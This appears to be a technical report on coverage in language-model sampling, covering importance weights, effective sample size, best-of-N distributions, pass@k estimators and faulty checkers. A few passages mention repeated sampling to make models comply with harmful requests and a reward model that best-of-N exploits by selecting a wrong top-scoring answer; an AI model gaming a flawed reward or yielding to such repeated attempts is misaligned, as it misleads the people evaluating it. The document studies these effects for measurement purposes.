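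If a response consists of 100 independent yes-or-no tokens, and the proposal picks yes 50 per cent of the time and the target 70 per cent, the KL divergence is 8.2 nats. This gives a sample size of exp(8.2), or about 3,700. The log ratio has a standard deviation of 3.9 nats, so the sample size is uncertain by a factor of roughly 50 in either direction. This margin matters less for longer responses, because KL grows in proportion to length and the standard deviation only with its square root. An older method bases the sample size on the variance of the estimate, which leads to the coverage coefficient C, about 2.8 million here. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn that variance-based sample sizes are often much larger than good performance requires.

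For a rare event, a small absolute error isn't enough, because an estimate of zero would already be close. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the sample size then depends on the KL divergence from the target restricted to the event. If the event is response d, the restricted target always gives d, so its KL divergence is log 1,000 and the sample size is of the order of 1,000. For the whole target, the sample size would have been exp(2.84), or about 17.

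### The distribution that best-of-N produces

Best-of-N has an output distribution of its own, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write down exactly. If no two responses have the same score, best-of-N returns y when none of the N draws scores higher than y but at least one of them is y. Let F(y) be the chance that one draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. Then

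π_N(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

For c, this probability is 0.999^N − 0.99^N. The table gives all four probabilities when d scores highest and a scores lowest, followed by the total variation distance from the target and the KL divergence from π_ref in nats.

| N | a | b | c | d | Distance from target | KL from π_ref | log N − (N−1)/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.556 | 0.086 | 0.010 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
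| 100 | 0.000 | 0.366 | 0.539 | 0.095 | 0.14 | 3.15 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.368 | 0.632 | 0.53 | 5.44 | 5.91 |
| 10,000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.90 | 6.91 | 8.21 |

At N = 10 the distance is almost exactly the minimum any rule can reach with ten draws. Best-of-N is fairly close to the target by N = 100, but it moves away again as N grows further, towards always returning d. This doesn't reduce the reward when the scores are perfect, but it becomes a problem when the reward model is imperfect.

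The last column is a formula that many papers have used as the KL divergence of best-of-N. It treats each draw as a rank u distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. The highest of N ranks has density N × u^(N−1), and the average logarithm of this density is log N − (N−1)/N. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is an upper bound and is not exact in general. Their counterexample has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-N can at most return the better one every time, so its KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

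The formula is accurate when the N draws are almost certainly all different. Beirami and colleagues bound its error by 2N(N−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. For long responses δ may be tiny, and if it is one in a billion, the error at N = 1,000 is at most 0.002 nats. The formula can be badly wrong for short answers and for right-or-wrong rewards, where all correct responses tie. If ties are broken at random, the KL divergence with such a reward never exceeds log(1/p), however large N is. This limit is 2.3 nats when the base model's probability of a correct response is p = 0.1. Researchers often compare alignment methods by plotting reward against KL divergence, and in these cases the formula overstates how far best-of-N has moved from the base model.

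Beirami and colleagues also show that best-of-N beats a fresh draw from the base model with probability at most N/(N + 1). Without ties, the probability equals this bound, because each of the N + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best. The bound is 91 per cent for N = 10 and 99 per cent for N = 100, so most of the gain in win rate comes from the first few draws.

### Why averages over many problems improve slowly

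For a single problem, the chance that all k samples fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. The average failure rate over a benchmark can fall more slowly. In 2024, Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per problem and found that the share of problems solved (pass@k) kept rising over the whole range. On a set of competitive programming problems, the share solved by Gemma-2B, a small model, rose from 0.02 per cent to 7.1 per cent. For most models and tasks, −log(pass@k) was roughly a constant times a negative power of k, although some curves, such as that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of formal proofs, fitted poorly. When few problems remain unsolved, −log(pass@k) is nearly equal to the failure rate, so the failure rate follows roughly the same power law.

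Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the difference by the spread of p across problems. Suppose p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k samples is then exactly 1/(k + 1). At k = 100, a problem with p = 0.1 is practically always solved, and the hardest 1 per cent of problems account for about 64 per cent of the failures. Each further increase in k disposes of some of these problems and leaves still harder ones. More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of p near zero is C × p^(b−1), then for large k

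−log(pass@k) ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, a constant for given b. Under mild conditions the converse also holds, so a power law in k implies a power-law density near p = 0. With evenly spread p, b is 1 and ten times as many samples cut failures tenfold. With b = 0.5 they cut failures only by a factor of 3.2.

The same explanation covers an exception: when other researchers repeatedly tried to get models to comply with harmful requests, the failure rate for Llama 3 8B fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that every request succeeded within the sampling budget, so the data had no tail of nearly impossible cases. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) states more generally that if the density of p vanishes fast enough near zero, for instance like exp(−c/p), the average failure rate falls faster than any power of k.

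Predicting from a power law fitted to a limited number of samples is still risky, because problems with p far below 1/k look almost identical to impossible ones. In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) prove that n samples per problem generally don't determine pass@k beyond k = n, even with an unlimited number of problems. They construct two distributions of p that give identical expected results for 64 samples per problem, although one leads to a power law and the other eventually to exponential decay. They also used the data from Brown and colleagues to estimate the range of possible failure rates at k = 1,000 given 16 samples per problem. Across four combinations of model and benchmark, the highest and lowest rates consistent with the evidence differed by factors from 1.5 to more than 2,600.

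The tail also affects how to divide a budget among problems. Working on each problem until it is solved takes 1/p draws on average. When b is below 1, the mean of 1/p over problems is infinite, and the number of problems solved this way grows only as the budget to the power b. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) describes b below 1 as the more common case for language models. The paper's alternative is to give every unsolved problem one attempt in turn and drop each problem once it is solved. In the previous section's example, with p = 0.5 on nine prompts and 0.001 on the tenth, 1/p averaged about 102, whereas giving each prompt one attempt takes only about 2.2 draws per solved problem at first. Meir and colleagues prove that no other schedule of independent attempts solves more problems on average when nobody knows in advance which ones are hard. The advantage lasts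 as long as there are new problems to try, but once only the hard ones remain, each again takes about 1,000 draws.

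## What do importance weights reveal about coverage?

The previous section calculated sample sizes from a table that lists every response with its probabilities under the proposal and the target. Nobody has such a table for a real language model. But if the proposal and the target are both models that a developer can run, the developer can draw responses from the proposal and divide each response's probability under the target by its probability under the proposal. These density ratios are called importance weights. Their spread indicates how good the coverage is, at least for the part of the target that the draws reach.

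### Effective sample size

The usual summary of a batch is its effective sample size (ESS). For n draws with weights w₁ to w_n,

ESS = (w₁ + … + w_n)² / (w₁² + … + w_n²)

The ESS equals n when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single draw has all the weight. In the four-response example, 1,000 draws from the base model typically contain 900 copies of a with weight 0, 90 of b with weight 5.6, nine of c with weight 44.4 and one of d with weight 100. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 30,600, so the ESS is about 33.

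This number follows from the coverage coefficient C. Under the proposal, the average weight is always 1, because multiplying π_ref(y) by π*(y)/π_ref(y) leaves π*(y), and the target's probabilities add up to 1. The average squared weight is the sum of π*(y)²/π_ref(y), which is exactly C. For a large batch, the numerator is therefore close to n² and the denominator close to nC, so

ESS ≈ n/C

With C = 30.6, 1,000 draws are worth about 33.

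As *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (Mousavi and Elvira, 2026) explains, "worth" 33 draws means that 33 draws taken directly from the target would give an estimate with the same variance. The formula only approximates this number because it ignores what is being estimated. If we divide the weights by their sum, as is common, 1,000 draws are indeed worth 33 direct draws for estimating how often the target gives b, but only 11 for estimating how often it gives d, because nearly all the information about d comes from one or two draws.

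Mousavi and Elvira list two other effective sizes, which also use only the weights. For large batches, each of the three corresponds to a measure of coverage from earlier in the report.

| Effective size | How to compute it from weights that sum to 1 | Large-batch value | Example, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Exponential of the weights' entropy | n/exp(KL) | 59 |
| ESS | One divided by the sum of squares | n/C | 33 |
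| Inverse maximum | One divided by the largest weight | n/C_∞ | 10 |

### Telling the two faults apart

An ESS of 33 doesn't by itself show whether over-coverage, under-coverage or both caused it. In the example, 900 of the 1,000 weights are zero, which indicates over-coverage and would alone reduce the ESS to 100. The remaining 100 weights are very unequal, and ten draws (the nine c's and the d) hold half of the total. These few large weights indicate under-coverage, and they reduce the ESS from 100 to 33.

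It therefore helps to report both the share of draws with a weight well above zero and the ESS among those draws. The earlier proposal wasted just as many draws on a but gave b, c and d in the target's proportions. Its share would again be 10 per cent, but all 100 useful draws would have the same weight, so their ESS would be 100.

The acceptance rate of rejection sampling is harder to interpret because it is low both when most draws have weights near zero, which indicates over-coverage, and when a single response has a very large weight. In the example, each problem multiplies the number of draws per acceptance by ten.

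Small weights can also be a sign of under-coverage. If the weights in a batch average far below 1, the batch probably lacks the responses that hold most of the target's probability, as in the undersized samples that Chatterjee and Diaconis studied.

### The shape of the tail

*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2017) uses the largest weights in a batch to estimate how the distribution of weights continues beyond them. From S draws, it takes the M largest weights, where M is the smaller of S/5 and 3√S, or about 95 for 1,000 draws. It then fits a generalised Pareto distribution to them, a curve that approximates the upper tail of most textbook distributions. The curve's shape parameter k, estimated by k-hat, describes how slowly the tail falls. When k is positive, the chance that a weight exceeds t falls roughly as t^(−1/k), so the weights have a finite variance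 only if k is below 0.5, and a finite mean only if k is below 1.

When k-hat is below 0.5, ordinary importance sampling works, although its error grows as k-hat approaches 0.5. Between 0.5 and about 0.7, Vehtari and colleagues still got useful estimates by smoothing, which replaces the M largest weights with values predicted by the fitted curve. Above 0.7, convergence was impractically slow and the error estimates were unreliable, so they recommend that software warn the user. The 2017 paper uses these thresholds for any number of draws. It also advises computing k-hat for the weight multiplied by the quantity of interest, which can have a heavier tail than the weight alone.

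In the earlier example of graded responses, the weight for the first target grows by a factor of 1.2 each time the base model's probability of reaching a grade halves, so k is log 1.2/log 2, or 0.26. For the second target, which came from a weaker KL penalty, the weight grows by a factor of 1.8 per grade, so k is 0.85. A batch of 1,000 draws contains on average only about one response with a grade of 10 or higher, but those grades hold 0.6 per cent of the first target's probability and 35 per cent of the second's. A k-hat near 0.85, estimated from how the weights grow across the lower grades, would warn that the batch covers the second target poorly.

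The variance is technically finite in both cases because the grades stop at 100, which bounds the weights. The same is true of any model with a finite list of responses, provided it can produce every response the target can. But 1,000 draws contain no grades near 100, and k-hat describes the tail over the range the draws reach.

### Responses that no draw contains

Extrapolating a tail works only if the missing responses lie on it. Response d doesn't belong to any smooth tail, and 37 per cent of batches of 1,000 miss it. The weights in such a batch add up to about 901 and their squares to about 20,600, so the ESS is 39. A typical batch that contains d has a lower ESS, 33, even though the batch without d misses a tenth of the target. With two d's, the ESS falls to about 30.

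Worse coverage makes the false reading more common. If the base model gave d once in a million draws, n/C would fall to 0.1, so 1,000 draws would be equivalent to less than one. Yet 99.9 per cent of batches would still have an ESS of about 39.

Yang and colleagues describe the same problem for the chi-squared divergence, whose largest contributions come from responses the proposal rarely produces. In a small constructed case, their proposal concentrated on one side of the target region, and most batches severely underestimated the chi-squared divergence. Estimates of the KL divergence averaged over the proposal's own draws stayed close to the true value. This KL divergence is easier to estimate because it depends mostly on responses the proposal produces often, but for the same reason it is poor at detecting responses the proposal omits.

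The average weight can partly check whether a batch has missed some of the target distribution. In a batch without d, the average is about 0.90 instead of 1, and the gap is d's target probability. In a batch of 1,000, this gap is weak evidence of a missing response, because the average varies by about 0.17 from batch to batch anyway. If the chance of sampling d were one in a million, even 100,000 draws would usually miss it, but an average of 0.90 would then be about seven standard errors too low. We would know that something was missing, but not what. The check needs exact probabilities for both distributions, so it can't be used when the target is known only up to a constant, as when it is defined by a reward model and a KL penalty. And if the missing response had a target probability of one in a million, leaving it out would hardly change the average.

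### Adding a second proposal

A more direct remedy is to draw some of the samples from a different proposal. Suppose again that the four responses are single tokens, and that we take 500 draws from the base model and 500 at temperature 2, which replaces each probability with its square root and rescales. At temperature 2, the model produces d 2.3 per cent of the time, so the chance that all 1,000 draws miss d falls from 37 per cent to about five in a million.

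Paananen, Piironen and colleagues (2020), in *Implicitly Adaptive Importance Sampling*, recommend weighting such draws by the balance heuristic, which treats them all as draws from the mixture. With g as the second proposal, the weight of y is

w(y) = π*(y) / (½ π_ref(y) + ½ g(y))

Response d now has a weight of 8.3 instead of 100, no weight exceeds 10.3, and the ESS of 1,000 draws rises from 33 to about 152. If we divided each draw's target probability only by its probability under the proposal that produced it, a d from the base model would still have a weight of 100. The mixture formula requires us to compute every draw's probability under every proposal.

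A poor choice of g does limited harm. The mixture gives each response at least half the probability that π_ref gives it, so no weight can be more than twice what it would be when sampling from π_ref alone. Paananen and colleagues cite a result that, with an equal split and a large sample, the variance is at most twice that of importance sampling with the better of the two proposals alone.

Several proposals help only if they reach different places. The effective number of proposals (ENP), which Mousavi and Elvira introduced, measures how far they do. For every draw, it compares the total weight of similar draws from all proposals with the weight of similar draws from its own proposal. Averaging this ratio over a proposal's draws gives its redundancy ρ, which is 1 if no other proposal produces similar draws. With v as each proposal's share of the total weight,

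ENP = 1 / Σ v²ρ

If five proposals are in the same place, each v is 1/5 and each ρ is 5, so the ENP is 1. Mousavi and Elvira tested the measure on a two-dimensional target with five separate peaks.

| Arrangement of the proposals | ESS as a share of draws | ENP |
|---|---|---|
| Five, one at each peak | 0.79 | 5.0 |
| Five, all at the same peak | 0.73 | 1.0 |
| Six, in two groups of three duplicates | 0.79 | 2.0 |

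The ESS hardly differs between the first two rows, because the weights around a single peak are even and the four empty peaks contribute nothing. In a second experiment, 50 proposals started at one peak and adapted over 40 rounds. Without relocation, they reached an average of 3.6 of the five peaks. When 40 per cent of them were relocated each time the ESS fell below half the number of draws, the average rose to 4.75, with 22 relocations per run. When a low ENP triggered the relocation instead, they reached 4.9 peaks with about one relocation per run.

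The ENP also uses only the samples drawn, so it doesn't account for peaks that were never sampled. Two distinct proposals on two of the five peaks would get a perfect score of 2, even though the other three peaks went unsampled. Applying the ENP to text would also require deciding when two responses count as similar, which is much less obvious than distance in a plane.

### Rare events with known probabilities

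One can also test a proposal on a question whose answer is available by other means. Yang and colleagues did this for the altered model copies that they use as proposals for rare events. With p as the original model, q as the altered copy, and Φ(y) equal to 1 if response y contains the event and 0 otherwise, the estimate from N draws is the average of

Φ(y) × p(y)/q(y)

If μ is the true probability and r is how often the proposal produces the event, the variance of the estimate is

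(μ²/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the target (p restricted to the event) and the proposal's distribution within the event. The first term in the brackets measures how scarce the event still is under the proposal, and the second how unevenly the proposal treats the different ways in which the event can happen. Together they equal C − 1. For the four-response table, with b, c and d as the event, they are 9 and 20.6.

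A proposal that only makes the event frequent can therefore give a poor estimate. Suppose an event has a probability of ten in a billion, six through one route and four through another. A proposal that takes the first route half the time and the second once in 10,000 draws produces the event in about half of its draws, but a batch of 128 draws misses the second route 98.7 per cent of the time. The estimate is then about 40 per cent too low, yet the ESS among the draws that contain the event is at its maximum because they all have the same weight. In the other 1.3 per cent of batches, the estimate is at least 30 times too high. Yang and colleagues monitored the ESS while constructing their proposals, but treated it as coarse feedback for this reason.

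In each of the main test events, a given token appears at least once in a continuation of 10 to 50 tokens. At each step of an ordinary run, the model already computes the probability that this token comes next. Summing these probabilities in each run, up to and including the step where the token first appears, and then averaging the sums over runs gives the probability of the event. Every run contributes information, even if the token never appears. For the rarest events reported, the standard error of this reference value was about 1 per cent. Estimating a one-in-a-billion probability to within 10 per cent by counting occurrences would take around 100 billion runs.

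Yang and colleagues also had to choose an error measure that wouldn't hide errors caused by under-coverage. In mean squared relative error, an underestimate contributes at most 1 to the average, however severe, while a hundredfold overestimate contributes 9,801. For one token with a probability near one in ten billion, the estimates were systematically too low, yet by this measure the method's advantage over plain sampling was larger than for any other token. They therefore report the largest error, in powers of ten, after excluding the worst 5 per cent of repetitions.

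In a test on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, 128 draws from the proposal were used to estimate the probabilities of 60 events, which ranged from one in a billion to one in ten million. The estimates were off by an average of 1.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 15. For the 50-token events in the upper part of that range, getting within a factor of ten took about 1,100 draws from the proposal, compared with 92 million with plain sampling. Counting the compute used to make the proposal, the method used about 950 times less compute than plain sampling.

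The advantage shrank when the event could occur in more ways. The method needed 1,152 draws for the words "the", "was" and "connect" to appear in that order within ten tokens. It needed 4,096 for the same words in any order, although that event is three times as common, because the proposal has to cover every ordering. The method also needed about four times as many draws on the larger Gemma-2 model, with 2.6 billion parameters, as on GPT-2 Small at the same length. These events are convenient because the correct answer can be worked out from their structure. There is no such reference value for an agent deleting a database, so good results on tokens are only indirect evidence about failures of that kind.

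### Evaluating best-of-N from old data

In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who has one response per prompt from the base model, knows whether each is correct, and wants to estimate the accuracy of best-of-N. The proposal is the base model, and the target is best-of-N's output distribution. If ties are negligible, a response's weight is the rank density from the previous section, N × u^(N−1), where u is the share of the base model's responses that score lower. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues estimate u from further samples, so they don't need any response's probability.

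No weight can exceed N, so an unseen response can't have an unlimited ratio, as it could in the rare-event problem. We can also predict the effective sample size (ESS) in advance. The average squared weight is N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2, so 3,973 prompts with N = 256 give a predicted ESS of 31. Estimating the ranks from 512 stored responses per prompt adds noise and lowers the prediction to about 23.

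On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Schweisthal and colleagues measured an effective sample size (ESS) of 3,973 at N = 1, about 25 at N = 256 and about 10 at N = 512. At N = 512, only 0.5 per cent of the prompts had any weight. The base model's responses cover the best-of-256 distribution thinly, because most of them would almost never be selected from a set of 256.

Across six combinations of base model and reward model at N = 256, averaging the weighted results gave 95 per cent confidence intervals that contained the true accuracy 92 to 95 per cent of the time. But the intervals were 0.63 to 0.74 wide, on a scale from 0 to 1. Schweisthal and colleagues propose a method that first predicts whether each response is correct, then uses the weights only to correct the prediction's errors. Its intervals were 0.13 to 0.36 wide, but they contained the true accuracy only 75 to 90 per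 cent of the time, which Schweisthal and colleagues attribute to the weak overlap between the two distributions.

They also used the estimates to choose N, with a rule that stays at N = 1 unless the data support an improvement. For one pairing of model and reward model where N = 1 was the best choice, the rule picked a harmful N in 14 per cent of runs with a maximum N of 256, and in 33 per cent with a maximum of 512.

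## How is coverage estimated from sampled successes?

Computing importance weights requires each response's probability under the target, which is unknown for most tasks. But if a checker can mark responses right or wrong, and the target is the base model restricted to its correct responses, coverage depends only on p, the probability that a single sample is correct. Coverage can then be estimated by counting correct samples.

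### The pass@k estimator

Suppose a developer draws n responses to one problem, finds that c of them are correct, and wants to know pass@k for some k no larger than n. Drawing one batch of k and recording whether it contains a success gives a yes-or-no answer that varies a lot from batch to batch. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, use every batch of k that the n responses contain. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n. Of the C(n, k) possible batches, C(n−c, k) contain only failures, so the share with at least one success is

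1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k)

With n = 100, c = 2 and k = 10, nearly all the factors cancel, and the share of batches with no successes is (90 × 89)/(100 × 99) ≈ 0.809. The estimate of pass@10 is therefore 1 − 0.809 = 0.191.

The estimator is unbiased because any particular k independent responses all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the average share of all-failure batches is also (1 − p)^k. Putting the observed success rate into the formula for pass@k, which gives 1 − 0.98^10 = 0.183 here, produces an estimate that is too low on average. It amounts to drawing the batch with replacement, so the same failure can count twice. The bias is larger when n is close to k. If p is 0.02 and n and k are both 10, this estimate averages 0.123, while the true value is 0.183.

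An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. If 2 of 100 samples succeed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for p runs from 0.0024 to 0.070, which corresponds to a pass@10 between 2 and 52 per cent. Averaging over many problems reduces this error.

The proof also assumes independent samples. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) acknowledges that its search method breaks this assumption, because one run produces all of its samples together, but says the bias should be small. Deliberately coupling samples can have a larger effect. If p is 0.1, ten independent draws contain a success 65 per cent of the time, but a sampler that made exactly one of every ten draws correct would always succeed. Helcig and Jaggi (2026), in *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models*, prove that this gain of 35 percentage points is the most that coupling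 ten samples can add without changing each sample's own distribution.

### What zero successes show

If none of the n responses is correct, the estimate is 0 for every k up to n, but p may still be above 0. The largest p compatible with 1,000 failures at the 95 per cent level solves (1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, which gives about 0.003. For other values of n the bound is close to 3/n, so lowering it to one in a million would take about three million failures with no successes. At p = 0.003, a 90 per cent chance of at least one success takes about 770 draws, and a lower p takes more.

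Some benchmark problems show no successes just by chance. Of 100 problems with success probability p = 0.003, about five will show no success in 1,000 draws each.

A comparison in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* shows how much can depend on such cases. With 1,024 samples per question, a base model solved 27 of the 30 questions in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and the same model solved 25 after reinforcement learning. The whole drop came from two questions, one of which the base model had solved three times and the other once. If training had changed nothing, three successes in the pooled 2,048 samples would all come from the base model one time in eight, and a single success would one time in two. On AIME 2025, the model solved more questions after training than before. Drawing several thousand more samples on just the questions responsible for such a change would take little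 compute and show whether the change is real.

### Why average accuracy misleads

For a benchmark, pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over problems. Averaging p first and then applying the formula gives a higher number. For example, suppose a benchmark has two problems, with p = 0.5 and p = 0.001. 100 draws almost always solve the first and solve the second 9.5 per cent of the time, so pass@100 is 0.55. Applying the formula to the average p of 0.25 gives practically 1.

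The error can be just as large on real data. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27 per cent of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten draws would give 96 per cent coverage. Coverage calculated from the per-problem success rates is 61 per cent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

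Average accuracy can also rank two cases in the opposite order from coverage at larger k. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* compares two hypothetical sets of three problems, one with success rates of 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9 and the other with 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. The first set has a pass@1 of 53 per cent and the second 13 per cent. The second set is ahead by k = 11, and at k = 100 it has nearly reached 100 per cent, while the first is at 70 per cent. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the whole pass@k curve, which in that paper runs from k = 1 to k = 256.

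When k is very large, pass@k hardly distinguishes problems a model solves reliably from those it solves rarely. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) therefore uses Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves with probability at least τ. If a model solves one problem with probability 0.5 per sample and another with probability 0.001, pass@10,000 is nearly 1 for both, but Cover@0.1 over the pair is one half.

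### Correct answers for the wrong reasons

All of these calculations assume that the checker's verdicts are correct. A checker that compares only final answers also accepts lucky guesses, and repeated sampling gives a model many chances to guess. On a four-option question, random guessing has a pass@10 of 94 per cent, which is why *INFUSER* (2026) leaves pure multiple-choice benchmarks out of its pass@k curves. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, but a uniform random guesser would still get a given question right at least once in 1,024 attempts with probability 64 per cent. The simplest way to check for this problem is to compute the pass@k of random guessing.

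Reading the solutions is more informative. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check responses with correct final answers for skipped steps, logical errors, miscalculations and misread concepts. Flawed solutions made up a larger share of the correct answers on harder benchmarks. They also inflated pass@N more than best-of-N accuracy, so the gap between the two shrank when people graded the solutions. The study predates most models that write long chains of reasoning.

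In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) look for guessed answers without having a person read the responses. They cut off a correct response at successive points, have the model finish it 128 times from each point, and record how often it reaches the right answer. If that rate stays near zero until the very end, the written reasoning probably did not lead to the answer. On AIME 2024, the rate followed this pattern in 20 per cent of correct responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B, 14 per cent from Qwen2.5-7B, and none from the much larger reasoning model Qwen3-32B.

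A third approach has another language model judge the reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines CoT-Pass@K, which uses the same estimator but counts a response in c only if its final answer is correct and the other model judges its chain of thought correct. In the example with two successes in 100, rejecting one would lower the estimate for 10 samples from 0.191 to 0.10.

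The method depends on the judge noticing errors. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested whether judges do so by planting errors in 720 correct solutions. Wen and colleagues used the judge labelled R1-distill in the table.

| Version of the solution | Accepted by V4-Flash | Accepted by Qwen3.6 | Accepted by R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
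| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| The answer changed everywhere it appears | 25% | 54% | 62% |

The judges missed the error in the middle entirely. Two of them reacted strongly to a wrong final answer, but less strongly when the reasoning agreed with it. With Qwen3.6 as judge, the difference between pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 averaged 19.7 points for an older generation of models and 4.1 for a newer one. Because the judges can miss flawed reasoning, the smaller difference is weak evidence that the newer models reason soundly. Anyone who uses a judge should first test it on planted errors, and should read by hand the solutions to problems with only one or two successes, because these problems determine pass@k at large k.

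### Checkers that make mistakes

Unit tests accept some wrong programs, which can inflate estimates of coverage. Suppose a test suite accepts every correct program and 1 per cent of wrong ones, on a problem where each sampled program has probability p = 0.001 of being correct. At least one of 100 programs then passes 67 per cent of the time, although the true pass@100 is 9.5 per cent. About ten of every eleven programs that pass are wrong.

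Iyengar gives the consequence for a system that returns a random accepted response. If each draw is accepted with probability s, and is both accepted and correct with probability a, the chance of returning a correct response after N draws is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

This never exceeds a/s, which is 0.091 here, however many samples one draws.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that on a set of programming problems, the share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests rose with the number of attempts, largely because of tasks with poor tests. The share can rise even though attempts are independent, because easy problems produce a passing program early. A first pass after many attempts usually comes from a hard problem, where an attempt is more likely to produce a wrong program that passes than a correct one.

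Checkers also reject correct work, which looks the same as poor coverage. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports an audit that found 28 checker defects in a benchmark for coding agents, 24 of which caused the checker to reject correct work. The researchers had at first blamed the model for 27 of the 28. Running a known correct solution through the checker catches many such defects, and running a stricter second test on accepted responses catches incorrect work that the checker passed.

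### Sampling settings and response limits

The best temperature depends on k. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen, Tworek and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the samples more varied, which can help pass@100 because only one of the 100 samples has to be correct. Comparing two models at a single temperature can therefore favour one of them only because that temperature suits it better. One can check for this by trying several temperatures for each model and each k, and choosing the best on problems not used in the comparison.

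The prompt format also matters. A checker that looks for the answer in a box will reject a correct answer stated elsewhere, so it helps to read some failures and try a second template. Taşaltı and colleagues measured the effect of a related change, switching on the "thinking" mode of two small Qwen3.5 models, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per response. On the 30 problems of AIME 2026, pass@64 fell from 91.7 to 40.0 per cent in English, but only from 88.3 to 85.0 per cent in Turkish translation. The token limit was reached by 86.7 per cent of the English responses, compared with 39.9 per cent of the Turkish ones, so the fall in English doesn't show that thinking harms reasoning in that language.

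Raising the limit to 65,536 tokens confirmed the explanation. The share of English responses cut off fell from 84–90 per cent to 9–18 per cent, and pass@64 rose from 40.0 to 96.7 per cent. For a user who must keep the lower limit, the lower pass@64 is the real coverage, because the limit is part of the proposal. But it is a poor measure of what the model could do with a higher limit. Reports of pass@k should include the share of responses that hit the limit.

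### Telling the causes apart

Best-of-N sampling succeeds only when a correct response is among the draws and the selector picks it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues drew 100 samples per problem from Codex-S, a further fine-tuned version of Codex. They solved 77.5 per cent of problems by keeping a sample that passed the unit tests, but only 44.5 per cent by keeping the one with the highest average log-probability per token. For 33 per cent of problems, therefore, a correct sample was drawn but not selected. Majority voting has a similar weakness when correct answers are rare. Iyengar points out that in the data from Brown and colleagues, majority voting stays near 43 per cent on MATH while coverage reaches 98 per cent.

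Success counts can't fully separate over-coverage from under-coverage, because a low p means both that most draws are wrong and that correct responses are rare. In practice, the distinction depends on how 1/p compares with the sampling budget. In the four-response example, reaching a 90 per cent chance of at least one success takes 22 draws if the checker accepts b, c and d, but about 2,300 if it accepts only d.

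When none of a model's samples solve a problem, giving the model part of a solution can show where the difficulty lies. Bachmann and colleagues gave weaker models the start of a stronger model's reasoning, and as little as the first 20 per cent let them solve some problems they had not solved before. The weaker models could complete the rest of the solution to these problems, so their coverage was poor mainly at the opening steps.

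The four causes can occur together, so the table starts with the one quickest to rule out. It is meant for a checker that has passed the tests above.

| Cause of failure | Signs in the samples | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Response budget too small | Many responses stop at the token limit without a final answer | Raise the limit on the same problems and see whether pass@k jumps |
| Bad selector | pass@N is high, but the returned responses are correct much less often | Select from the same samples using known answers |
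| Over-coverage | Complete responses repeat a few wrong answers, but correct ones keep appearing at a steady rate | Draw two or three times 1/p samples; most batches should contain a success |
| Under-coverage | Complete responses, with no successes or only one or two in a budget of hundreds or thousands | Try another temperature, another prompt or a partial solution, and see whether correct responses become much more frequent |

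## Why can best-of-N get worse with more samples?

Each extra draw gives best-of-N another candidate to choose from, so with perfect scores its average reward never falls as N grows. With an imperfect reward model, each extra draw also adds a chance of drawing a response that the reward model scores too highly.

Suppose that b and c are the correct responses in the four-response example, so the true rewards of a, b, c and d are 0, 1, 1 and 0. The reward model scores them 0, 0.99, 0.99 and 1. The scores for a, b and c are almost exactly right, but d gets the top score even though it is wrong. Best-of-N returns a correct response if the draws include b or c and don't include d, which happens with probability 0.999^N − 0.9^N.

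| N | 1 | 10 | 45 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct response | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| Average reward-model score | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

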